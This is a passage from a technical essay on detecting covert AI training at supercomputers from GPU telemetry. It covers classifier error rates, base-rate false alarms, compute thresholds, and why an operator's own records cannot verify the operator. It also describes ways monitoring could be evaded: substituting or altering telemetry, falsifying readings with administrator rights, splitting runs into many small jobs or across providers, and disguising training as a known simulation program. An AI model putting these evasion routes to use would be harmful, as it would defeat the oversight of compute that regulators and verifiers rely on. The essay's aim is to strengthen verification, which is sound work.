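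The appendix breaks down the results by type of disguise but gives no error rate for any non-AI program, so it is unclear how often the classifier mistook even the simple scientific programs for training. The overall false-positive rate of 3.06% sets only a loose limit. If every run contributed the same number of windows, that rate would amount to about 16 runs' worth of errors across the 537 non-training runs. The share of scientific work mistaken for training could then be anywhere from zero, if all the errors fell on inference, to about 25%, if they all fell on the 65 scientific runs.

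Even a test with no errors would be weak evidence about simulation in general. If 65 independent runs produced no false flags, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would be about 4.6%. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same few programs aren't independent samples of scientific computing.

Another appendix examines programs that resemble training, but doesn't include simulation. It compares their arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from GPU memory. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations, all of them neural networks running without weight updates, and 101 (35.3%) fell within the range for training. They reasonably conclude that a detector needs readings over time. Their list of gaps for future work includes data processing and inference for many users at once, but not production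 simulation.

The nine readings also lack counters for tensor-core use and NVLink traffic, which seem the most promising for recognizing simulation. The paper attributes part of the classifier's success to both, but the classifier can detect only their indirect effects, such as changes in power. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that DCGM's readings of both would add information.

In the Perlmutter data, Cankur and colleagues found that 44% of the 75,703 jobs used only the 64-bit units, which would be fairly good evidence against ordinary AI training. Tensor-core activity is much weaker evidence for AI training. Of the 21,165 jobs that used tensor cores, 13,721 also used the 64-bit units but no others. Many of these were probably simulations, since tensor cores on recent GPUs can also multiply 64-bit matrices.

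### What the energy argument shows

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics favors the detector. For a model with N weights, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many:

forward pass: 2N

forward and backward pass: 2N + 4N = 6N

A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations to process a token during inference and 42 billion during training. If energy use is proportional to the number of operations, training uses three times as much energy per token as inference. Someone hiding a training run can shift this energy use to another time or another GPU, but can reduce it only by doing less training.

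This is correct for energy per token, but a power reading doesn't include the number of tokens. Suppose a GPU draws 600 watts whether it trains a model or runs it. If it processes 3,000 tokens per second during inference and 1,000 during training, it uses 0.2 joules per token for inference and 0.6 for training. In a 30-second window, it uses 18,000 joules either way. The threefold difference can be detected only if the monitor also has the token count, for example from the records of a chatbot service.

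Inference often draws less power than training, and the researchers cite measurements from Microsoft's data centers that show this. When a language model generates text, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, which leaves its computing units partly idle. This, rather than the number of operations per token, explains the lower power draw. Reading a long prompt or serving many users at once keeps the computing units busier, so the difference in power between training and inference depends on how people use the model.

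Minos provides a counterexample to the idea that higher power means training. Jain and colleagues trained the language model LLaMA2-7B and also ran it for inference. Inference with a batch size of 32 fell into the high-power group, where most workloads exceeded the GPU's rated power in around 90% of readings, while training fell into the mixed group. This comparison concerns the distribution of power readings, not total energy, and other settings could have changed the result.

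The argument is even weaker for simulations, which have no forward pass that would take less computation than training. A simulation's energy use depends on the size of the grid or the number of atoms, the method, and the number of time steps. The ratio of 6N to 2N does not imply that a climate model should use more or less energy than a training run, per second or in total. A center could measure a particular simulation's normal energy use and look for departures from it, but it would need a baseline for each program and type of input. A program's power profile can change with its input, as it did in the Minos experiments.

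Jain and colleagues also grouped programs by their average use of the computing units and memory of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, but this grouping doesn't separate AI from simulation either. LLaMA2 training was in the memory-intensive group with the simulation program LSMS, while LLaMA2 inference was in the compute-intensive group with LAMMPS, another simulation program. The team had to shorten some runs, including both LLaMA2 runs, to fit the cluster's time limits, so the exact positions are uncertain.

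The classifier might still be able to distinguish simulation from training using some combination of its 166 features. Showing this would require tests on simulation codes, because the energy argument provides no evidence for it.

### Other tests of GPU counters

Several other recent studies use similar readings for different purposes, and their scores are easy to mistake for evidence about detecting training.

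| Study | Task | Programs | Score | Cost of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Tell training from everything else | Training, inference, simple non-AI programs | 98.2% accuracy | No measurable slowdown |
| Wave | Check the claimed size of a model during inference | Language models | 87–93% accuracy | 1,200–5,300% extra run time |
| Minos | Predict how a program responds to a lower clock limit | 18 AI, simulation and graph workloads | Average error of 4% for power and 3% for performance | One profiling run, about 90% less profiling time than testing every limit |

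*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to oversee AI models without access to the models themselves. A cloud company might promise customers a model of at least a certain size and secretly run a smaller, cheaper one. Wave reads detailed counters for the matrix multiplications and searches for a model size below the promised minimum that would still fit the readings. If it finds none, the promise holds. It can check a maximum size in the same way. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, shows what the team tested.

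The accuracy and overhead in the table come from Rahman and Tajdari, who cite Wave as earlier evidence that AI can be distinguished from work such as mining and rendering. But the published tests of Wave all concern the size of language models, so there is no false-positive rate for simulation. Wave's measurements would also be too slow for routine monitoring. With 1,200% extra run time, a one-minute program takes 13 minutes, and with 5,300% it takes 54 minutes. The slowdown comes from Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that developers normally use to study individual GPU functions.

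Minos includes the simulation codes LAMMPS, LSMS and MILC alongside the training of LLaMA2 and ResNet-50, so its selection of programs suits the question much better than that of the June 2026 classifier. Its task is less suitable, because it predicts power and speed. In the main test, Jain and colleagues held out each of 11 programs in turn and predicted its behavior from the most similar remaining program.

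Neither paper describes testing Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on the Minos simulation codes, but the experiment would be fairly easy. Rahman and Tajdari say they have released the classifier, and Jain and colleagues have published instructions for running their programs. Someone with NVIDIA GPUs could run the simulation codes, take nine readings a second, and count how often the classifier reports training.

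Three other studies show that readings can reveal something about a GPU's work, but none measures how often simulation looks like training. *GPU Under Pressure* (2025) combines telemetry and performance counters to estimate how much stress a program puts on a GPU. *ShadowScope* (2025) detects tampering by comparing counter readings from a GPU function with those from a trusted run, and its hardware-assisted version slows programs by 4.6% on average. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues look for signs that a GPU is in use even when neither the machine nor its software can be trusted.

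More recent work on detecting training has not filled the gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measures electric current with an external probe instead of using telemetry. Its non-AI programs are dense matrix multiplication, programs limited by memory speed, and artificial periodic loads. These are useful for testing whether a detector mistakes particular kinds of program for training, and the periodic loads are a sensible challenge for a detector that relies on periodic patterns, but again none of them is a production simulation code.

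## What the reported error rates would mean on a whole machine

The error rates of the June 2026 classifier look small, but a supercomputer runs so many jobs that false alarms can easily outnumber the cases a center is looking for. Perlmutter provides realistic numbers for an example. Cankur and colleagues counted 75,703 GPU jobs there in one month. Suppose 1% of them, or 757, were the training that the center wanted to find. With the recall of 98.9% and false-positive rate of 3.06% from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, the result would be:

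correct flags: 757 × 0.989 = 749

false alarms: 74,946 × 0.0306 = 2,293

precision: 749 / (749 + 2,293) = 25%

Staff would receive about 98 alarms a day, and three of every four would be false. If each alarm took half an hour to check, checking them all would take 49 hours of work a day.

These figures are only an illustration. The error rates are for 30-second windows from short runs on single machines, not whole Perlmutter jobs, and most of the non-training runs in that test were AI inference. The job count leaves out jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used their GPUs, so a center that screened every job would have more to check.

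Precision depends heavily on how common the training is:

| Share of jobs that are the training sought | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75 | 2,314 | 3% |
| 1% | 749 | 2,293 | 25% |
| 10% | 7,487 | 2,085 | 78% |

Computer security has long had the same problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recalls that Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion detectors need a low false-alarm rate to be useful, and argues that people still don't understand how low. In the 1% example, a precision of 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the reported rate. Establishing a rate that low would require testing about 2,700 independent non-training jobs with no false flags.

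The example also assumes that none of the other 74,946 jobs is training that the center permits. If another 5% of all jobs were permitted training, the center would get about 3,743 alarms from those jobs and 2,178 from work that isn't training. Only 11% of all alarms would then come from the training it was looking for.

Screening only the jobs that used more than one node, 11,520 of the 75,703, can raise precision. If all 757 training jobs were among them, false alarms would fall to 329 and precision would rise to about 69%. But if the training jobs were spread evenly over jobs of all sizes, precision would stay at 25% and the center would miss about 85% of the training jobs.

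Starting with larger jobs makes more sense when a center counts computing time instead of jobs. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 118,276 jobs from Perlmutter's regular queue in July 2024. Single-node jobs were 80% of the total but used only 18% of the node-hours. A center that ignored them would screen a fifth as many jobs and still cover 82% of the node-hours. But the June 2026 classifier has no measured error rate for multi-node jobs.

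### Combining windows into one decision

A center has to decide about jobs, not windows. Single-node jobs on Perlmutter last about 55 minutes on average, which is 110 windows of 30 seconds laid end to end. If the center flagged a job whenever any window looked like training, and errors occurred independently, it would flag 97% of ordinary jobs of that length:

1 − (1 − 0.0306)¹¹⁰ = 0.97

A majority vote seems to solve this. With only three windows and independent errors, the chance that at least two are wrong is

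3 × 0.0306² × 0.9694 + 0.0306³ = 0.28%

That would reduce the 2,293 false alarms to about 206, and with 110 windows they would practically disappear.

However, errors within a job are correlated. A simulation that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next, because it is repeating the same calculation. In the extreme case, the classifier gets every window wrong in 3.06% of the ordinary jobs and every window right in the rest. The center would then have 2,293 false alarms no matter how many windows it used per job.

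Real jobs lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors in a job are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For an average over n windows, the equivalent number of independent windows is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between them, 110 windows provide about as much evidence as two independent windows. The published test used 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs, an average of 19 per run, and each window shared half its readings with the next. The test therefore provides far less evidence than 26,496 independent windows would.

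Majority voting would also miss a job that trains for ten minutes of every hour. A center could instead limit a job's total time in flagged windows. It could also change the classifier's threshold, since the classifier gives each window a probability of training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want fewer. Whatever rule a center chooses, it has to measure the error rate on whole jobs, including programs that were not in the classifier's training data.

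### What changes the error rates in service

A real machine runs a different mix of programs from a laboratory test. On Stampede, a third of the identified jobs in the test ran VASP. If one program made up a third of Perlmutter's jobs and the classifier always mistook it for training, that program alone would cause about 25,000 false alarms a month. Staff could recognize and exclude the program after a few checks, but they would then need to check that nobody was running training jobs under its name.

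New kinds of work also keep arriving. The clearest measurements come from Summit in 2021. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, by Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, sorted about 60,000 jobs into 119 patterns of power use, then trained a classifier to recognize the patterns and tested it on later jobs. After one month of data the classifier covered 52 patterns on average, and after eleven months it covered 118.

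| Training data | Accuracy over the next week | Over the next month | Over the next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 months | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| 6 months | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 months | 87% | 92% | 49% |

With a random split of the year's jobs, accuracy was 86%. Testing on later jobs covered only patterns the classifier already knew, so new patterns alone do not explain the lower scores. The 49% figure is somewhat uncertain because one year of data allows only one test with nine months of training and three of testing. Also, the labels are power patterns, not program names.

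A second classifier, which decided whether a pattern was new, stayed much more accurate, at between 82% and 91%. Karimi and colleagues plan to look for new patterns every three or four months and have a person approve each one. Accuracy on a whole machine may be lower than they reported, because from about 200,000 jobs they kept only those in large, uniform groups.

Other prediction tasks show a similar loss of accuracy. Isakov, Currier and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Error Sources in HPC I/O Machine Learning Models*, predicted how fast jobs on two supercomputers would read and write files. A model trained on jobs from January 2018 to July 2019 had a low error on other jobs from that period, but the error rose sharply on later ones. Duplicate jobs, which run the same program and have identical recorded features, may explain part of the low error. They made up 54% of the jobs on Cori.

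More recently, *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) compared job runtime predictions on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The average error was 87.6 minutes for all jobs and 48.7 minutes for familiar ones. Neither study identified programs, but both suggest that testing on familiar work understates the error.

New hardware can reduce accuracy more suddenly, as it did for the June 2026 classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU. Training on several GPU models largely solved that problem. In an earlier experiment with CPUs, *Correlation-wise Smoothing* (2020) converted readings from three types of node into a common form, and a single random forest recognized programs with an F1 score of 0.995. The test seems to have mixed data from all three types, so it shows that one classifier can serve several known types, but not that it would work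 on a new one.

Driver updates can change GPU power readings even when the hardware and programs stay the same. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) reports tests of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs. Drivers released after March 30, 2023 offered three power readings instead of one. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the standard reading is a one-second average on newer GPUs and an instantaneous value on older ones. A classifier could therefore receive a different measurement under the same name after an upgrade.

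Yang and colleagues also found that the sensor on the A100, the GPU in Perlmutter, samples power only 25% of the time. In one test, NVIDIA's tool reported anything from 80 to 200 watts for the same GPU function, depending on which moments the sensor sampled. These gaps could easily cause errors in a classifier that relies on the rhythm of power draw, particularly if the training steps are short.

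Sharing hardware between jobs adds other kinds of errors, especially where a center divides a single GPU between jobs. The power reading covers the entire GPU board, so it can't separate two jobs on the same GPU. Jobs on separate nodes can also affect each other through the network and storage. Isakov and colleagues found that identical jobs started at the same time often differed by 5% or more in how fast they read and wrote files.

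Wrong labels make it hard to know whether a classifier is getting worse. Suppose a perfect classifier screened 74,946 jobs labeled "not training", but 1% of them were really training jobs with uninformative names. It would flag those 749 jobs, and staff who trusted the labels would count them as false alarms. A classifier trained on such labels would also learn to treat some training jobs as ordinary work. Staff therefore need to check a random sample of jobs by hand, including jobs that the classifier didn't flag, to learn how much it misses.

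Regular retraining can limit the decline. *Towards Continually Learning Application Performance Models* (2023) reports that its best model kept its accuracy while learning from changed data. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* describes models that sorted 1.5 million jobs into high and low power use over nine months, partly from the software named in job scripts. The median accuracy of the individual models was 97%, but overall accuracy was 89%, which suggests that accuracy was much lower in some periods. Sorting jobs into two power levels is also easier than telling training jobs from simulations.

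### Estimating the size of a training run

A classifier's label gives the kind of work but not its size, which a center can estimate with this formula:

operations = number of GPUs × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its tensor cores. Perlmutter has 7,168 of these GPUs, so at 40% of peak the whole machine would perform about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. From October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025, a US executive order set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for developers to report a training run. Perlmutter would take about 3.5 years to reach that threshold.

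The European Union uses lower thresholds. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model is "general-purpose" above 10²³ operations, typical of models with about a billion weights, and that it carries systemic risk above 10²⁵. The table gives the time each amount would take at 40% of peak:

| Operations | All 1,792 GPU nodes | 64 nodes | One node |
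|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 31 hours | 36 days | 6.3 years |
| 10²⁵ | 129 days | 9.9 years | 635 years |
| 10²⁶ | 3.5 years | 99 years | 6,350 years |

The scheduler's log records the number of GPUs and the time, but the share of peak speed is harder to find, and NVIDIA's "utilization" reading doesn't measure it. Cankur and colleagues estimated each job's speed by multiplying the peak speed of each arithmetic unit by the share of time it was active. This method would put an A100 whose tensor cores were active 30% of the time at about 94 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The estimate also depends on the number format, since the A100's ordinary 32-bit units have a peak of only 19.5 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit peak.

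The developer can also estimate the total from the number of weights and training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes both this method and the one based on hardware. At six operations per weight and token, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens needs 8.4 × 10²² operations, just under the lower EU threshold. A large difference between the two estimates would be a reason to look more closely, although failed runs and wasted computing could also explain it.

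Most small-model training falls far below any of these thresholds. Training a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 40 minutes on one Perlmutter node at 40% of peak. The average single-node job there runs longer than that, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations is more than 80 million times larger.

### Adding up a project's jobs

No job on Perlmutter can run longer than 48 hours, so a long training run has to be a chain of jobs that restart from checkpoints. At 40% of peak, a 48-hour job on 64 nodes performs about 5.5 × 10²¹ operations. Nineteen such jobs would together exceed 10²³ operations, although each is far below the threshold. The same amount of training would take about 1,160 single-node jobs, and a center that screened only larger jobs would examine none of them.

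Staff can address this without a classifier by adding up each project's GPU-hours. At full peak speed, an A100 would take about 89,000 hours to perform 10²³ operations. A project that has used fewer GPU-hours than that can't have reached the threshold on this machine with 16-bit training, whatever its jobs looked like. Perlmutter has about 5.3 million GPU-hours in a 31-day month, so at most 59 projects could use 89,000 each. Staff could ask each of those projects what it was running, which would be far easier than checking 3,042 alarms.

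Classification is then useful for dividing up the hours of the few large projects. Missing one job in a chain of 19 equal jobs lowers the estimated total by only about 5%, but a classifier that fails to recognize one job in the chain may fail on all of them.

A project's total of 200,000 GPU-hours could also have gone into one large model, hundreds of small ones, or a mixture of training and simulation. File records could help distinguish these cases if they show that each job read a checkpoint written by the previous one. To find the total for one model, the center would have to keep totals for longer than a month and combine projects that work on the same model. If a developer splits a run between several providers, which Rahman and Tajdari call compute structuring, the providers would have to combine their records.

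## Why an operator's own telemetry cannot verify the operator

All of these estimates depend on records that the center produces. Those records work for checking the center's users, but not for checking the center itself. An external verifier, an outside party that checks a facility without taking the operator's word, would have to judge the operator by the operator's own evidence.

### From sensor to report

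Suppose a GPU draws 412 watts at 14:20. A sensor on the board measures the power, the GPU's firmware converts the measurement to a number, and the driver makes that number available to other programs. Collection software such as LDMS reads it and sends it to a database. A classifier later uses it, along with thousands of other readings, to label the job, and the center's staff write a report based on the labels.

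Each link uses the previous link's output, so a false number from the driver reaches the report even if the database and the classifier work perfectly. The table shows who controls each link for three kinds of suspect.

| Link | Outside intruder | User with an account | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and firmware | The center has the hardware | The center has the hardware | The suspect has the hardware |
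| Driver | The center, unless the intruder gains administrator rights | The center | The suspect |
| Collecting software | The center, unless the intruder gains administrator rights | The center, except for tools that users can switch off | The suspect |
| Database | The center, unless the intruder breaks into it too | The center | The suspect |
| Classifier | The center | The center | The suspect, or a verifier who depends on the suspect's records |
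| Report | The center | The center | The suspect |

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a cloud customer who controls the programs on a rented machine but not its operating system or hardware. The customer can make a program behave unusually, but the readings still reflect what the GPU did, so a better classifier can help.

The argument fails if an intruder or a user gains administrator rights on a node, as intruders did on some machines in 2020. The suspect can then falsify that node's readings. Records from network switches or power distribution units may still be reliable, because the suspect would have to take over each of those systems separately.

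An operator's staff install the drivers, run the database and write the report, and the chips are in their building. Without having to break into any system, they could withhold records, alter them, or substitute records of other work. A verifier who receives only the finished records may have no way to tell.

### Why a better classifier doesn't help

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a center is secretly training a model. The center hands over its telemetry, and the verifier's classifier doesn't flag it. If the records are genuine and the classifier has the June 2026 recall of 98.9% and false positive rate of 3.06%, the chance falls to about 0.13%.

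But a center with something to hide might hand over records of ordinary work instead. If it would do so half the time, then:

chance of no flag if the center is training: 0.5 × 0.969 + 0.5 × 0.011 = 0.490

chance of no flag if it isn't: 0.969

remaining chance of secret training: (0.1 × 0.490) / (0.1 × 0.490 + 0.9 × 0.969) = 5.3%

A perfect classifier would give almost exactly the same answer:

| How often a center that is secretly training would substitute records | Remaining chance, June 2026 classifier | Remaining chance, perfect classifier |
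|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.13% | 0% |
| 10% of the time | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Half the time | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

The percentages for substitution are invented, and a verifier would have no good way to estimate the real ones. But if substitution is realistically possible, it matters far more than the classifier's error rate.

### Cloud companies as checkers of their customers

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues, accepts that providers of computing power will hold the records and proposes using this to regulate AI developers. A provider would first list the hardware configurations large enough to train the most advanced models. It would verify the identity of any customer who wants one, ask what the customer plans to do with it, and check the answer with a classifier. Staff would follow up on uncertain cases.

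This is a sensible use of telemetry because the customer doesn't control the records. Heim and colleagues consider it highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter billing data such as the type of hardware and the hours of use. Customers could change their programs to avoid some other checks, but the programs would probably run more slowly.

A government then has to trust the provider. Heim and colleagues recognize this and suggest spot checks, a registry of advanced chips and possibly licenses for providers. They are most concerned when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners, because both would gain from false reports. For these cases they recommend extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. Ansari points out that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on developers to report their own computing, with no independent technical check.

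### Moving the record into the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chip keep the record. At random moments, the firmware would copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of it. The operator would later have to produce a training history that explains those weights, and the verifier would test whether the history is authentic.

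Shavit doesn't expect the chip to protect itself completely, since an owner with unlimited physical access may be able to defeat its security features. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips for damage and missing logs. If 5% of an operator's chips took part in a forbidden run and each held a snapshot from it, a sample of 45 chips would include at least one of them with a probability of 90%:

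1 − 0.95⁴⁵ = 0.90

Inspection on a global scale would take far more work. Shavit estimates that with 10 million chips, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month would take about 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Simulation is a problem for this design because, as Shavit concedes, there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or running something like a climate model. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor. At a scientific center, the exempt share could be large. A classifier could help decide which chips to exempt, but only if the verifier could trust the classifier's input data.

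*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop on such mechanisms, attended by researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It argues that outsiders should be able to check claims about how a facility uses its computing power. Hardware could support this by reporting the amount of computing without revealing the model. Open problems include resisting tampering by states, protecting trade secrets and working with many chip designs and networks.

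*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a compromise between secrecy and inspection. Chips would issue receipts for their work, and software on the device would turn these into simple answers for the verifier. If the software can't do this, the verifier's representative could read the receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember.

### What on-chip readings would need

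Rahman and Tajdari name three conditions under which GPU readings could serve an external verifier:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring software must get its numbers from a source that the operator can't change.
- **Signed transmission.** The GPU side must sign the readings with a secret key held in hardware, so that the verifier can detect any later change. Including a fresh random number from the verifier shows that the readings aren't old ones.
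- **Verified monitoring software.** The verifier needs proof that the collector and the classifier are the agreed versions.

These conditions only work together. A signature shows who sent a number and that nobody changed it after signing, but a number that was already false can still be validly signed. The verifier also needs a complete list of the operator's chips, because accurate readings from one GPU give no information about another that the operator never declared. Shavit therefore proposes tracking chips from the factory onward.

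Current products only partly meet these conditions. Monfared and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to record their own use. Even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log, and anyone with administrator rights on the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Ansari notes that manufacturers designed those counters for debugging. He considers them the weakest of the proposed metering designs against a hostile owner.

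*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two related protections that already exist. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

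| Condition | In current products |
|---|---|
| Protected read path | No |
| Signed transmission | Partly: Confidential Computing can sign a program's result, but the GPU keeps no sealed log of its use |
| Verified monitoring software | Partly: secure boot and Confidential Computing can verify software, but a well-resourced owner may be able to defeat them |

The security record of these features is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's versions, and Monfared and colleagues cite low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA says its Confidential Computing isn't meant to resist advanced physical attacks. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production. As a rough guide to replacement cost, Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

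Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari also argues that the hardware should show visible traces of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be impossible to tamper with. That seems more realistic, but inspectors would still have to visit.

### Testing a GPU without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues rely on timing instead of the GPU's own readings. The verifier sends the GPU a task with fresh random numbers and measures how long the correct answer takes. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should come late. The team tried four tasks:

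- hash puzzles that use a lot of memory
- long calculations in which each step needs the previous result
- large matrix multiplications on the tensor cores
- hashing a large block of random data that the verifier has placed in the GPU's memory

On NVIDIA T4 and H100 GPUs, running a language model during the tests delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The memory test gave the clearest result. With a 60 GB block on an H100, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the GPU's. Qwen2.5-72B needed so much memory that part of the block no longer fit on the GPU, which caused a visible delay.

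Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as a study of detecting training, but the language models in these tests were running inference. The team didn't compare them with simulations and gives no false-positive or false-negative rates. A delay is evidence that something else is using the GPU, but it doesn't identify the other workload. A simulation that needed the same memory or arithmetic units would presumably delay the answer too.

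The tests also interfere with legitimate work. The three calculation tasks run continuously, draw power and slow other programs. The memory test runs only at random intervals and hardly slows anything, but it permanently occupies memory that a large simulation might need.

The method seems better suited to checking an operator's claim that a GPU is idle, since that check doesn't depend on the type of program. The verifier would still need to know which GPU had responded, and the team's hardware fingerprint identifies a GPU's model but not the individual chip.

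### Combining independent checks

Baker and colleagues describe a verification approach that combines six layers: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, external sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work.

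A combination of checks is strong when the checks are independent. If three independent checks each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But three checks that all use the operator's database can fail together, even if their methods are very different.

A verifier can combine evidence by comparing the hours that chips were active with the work that the operator declares. Suppose a center's A100s were active for 250,000 hours, and the center declares a training run of 10²³ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the run would account for about 223,000 hours, leaving 27,000 unexplained. At 50% of peak, it would account for only 178,000 hours, leaving 72,000 unexplained.

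The verifier has to assume that training runs fairly efficiently, or an operator could understate how much training it did. But an honest center with inefficient programs would then appear to have unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed efficiency on speeds that similar systems have reached, and helping less efficient operators reach them. The count of active hours must also come from a source the operator doesn't control, such as the power meters that Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

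A scientific center would also have to account for its simulation hours, which can't be worked out from the number of weights and tokens. Baker and colleagues list several options. The center could move simulations to chips that aren't specialized for AI, or the verifier could re-run parts of the simulations or examine their code. For work that isn't secret, the center could show everything. This last option could suit much academic research, and nobody would need to infer the program from telemetry.

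Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart take a similar approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An operator would keep a registry of what its chips did, and the verifier would re-run some of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work from outside measurements such as power will likely be difficult if the operator is a state. Temporary access to the code would help by giving the verifier correctly labeled examples from the same facility. They also argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

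Other proposals combine checks in much the same way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include checks built into chips, and all four also include inspectors and separate monitoring devices. If doubts remain, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the operator switch off the chips and let the verifier confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same last resort and its main drawback, that nobody could use those chips for permitted work either.

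### What the operator's records are still good for

A center's telemetry is still useful for enforcing rules on its users, and it can help establish who is responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to detect. A report would suggest that the customer was responsible, while failure to report an obvious violation would suggest that the provider was involved.

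Telemetry can also make a declaration specific enough to test. The statement "We did no prohibited training" is hard to check, but a verifier can re-run or ask about particular jobs if the center lists them with their nodes, times and programs. The center could also send the verifier a hash of its records every day. This would expose any later change to the records, but it wouldn't show that they were true when the center made them.

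Inspectors can compare these records with evidence from elsewhere. If the log shows a node as idle while an independent meter shows it drawing full power, the center needs to explain the discrepancy. Agreement between sources is reassuring only to the extent that the operator couldn't have arranged it. An operator has little reason to invent records of its own violations, so a database that shows undeclared training is strong evidence that it took place, while a clean database is only weak evidence that it didn't.

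### Public and closed centers

A public center with many outside users may be harder to misuse than a closed one, because more people have independent knowledge of what it does. Research groups know roughly how many GPU-hours they used and how long their jobs waited. They also publish results that required a certain amount of computing. A verifier could ask a random sample of groups whether the center's records of their jobs are correct.

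Whether users would notice a violation depends on its size. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about a third of Perlmutter's GPU nodes for a year, and users would almost certainly notice the longer queues. Few users would notice a run of 10²³ operations, which would occupy only 3.6% of the GPU nodes for 36 days.

Having many users also means more accounts for intruders and dishonest users to exploit, and a wider variety of programs gives a verifier more unfamiliar work to interpret. Ordinary users can't see the readings or the database, so they can't confirm that either is accurate. A government that funds a public center may be able to direct the center's staff, and some government machines run classified work that users can't discuss.

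Employees of a closed company could also be witnesses. According to Baker and colleagues, large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. But employees depend on the company for their jobs, while outside researchers have less to lose by contradicting a center's records.

A very large training run is therefore probably harder to hide at a public center, although nobody seems to have tested this. For small runs, the difference may be slight.

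## Measuring power from outside the operator's control

A verifier who can't rely on a center's records can attach their own power meter to the supply line. What a machine computes affects how much electricity it draws, and the operator can't edit readings that never pass through its systems. But the operator still controls everything behind the meter, including which programs run and any batteries that smooth the load. The meter's position also affects how much detail it can capture. A sensor on one GPU's supply cable can pick up changes that last less than a millisecond, while a meter at the building's input adds up the draw of thousands of chips.

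### Power fingerprints of scientific programs

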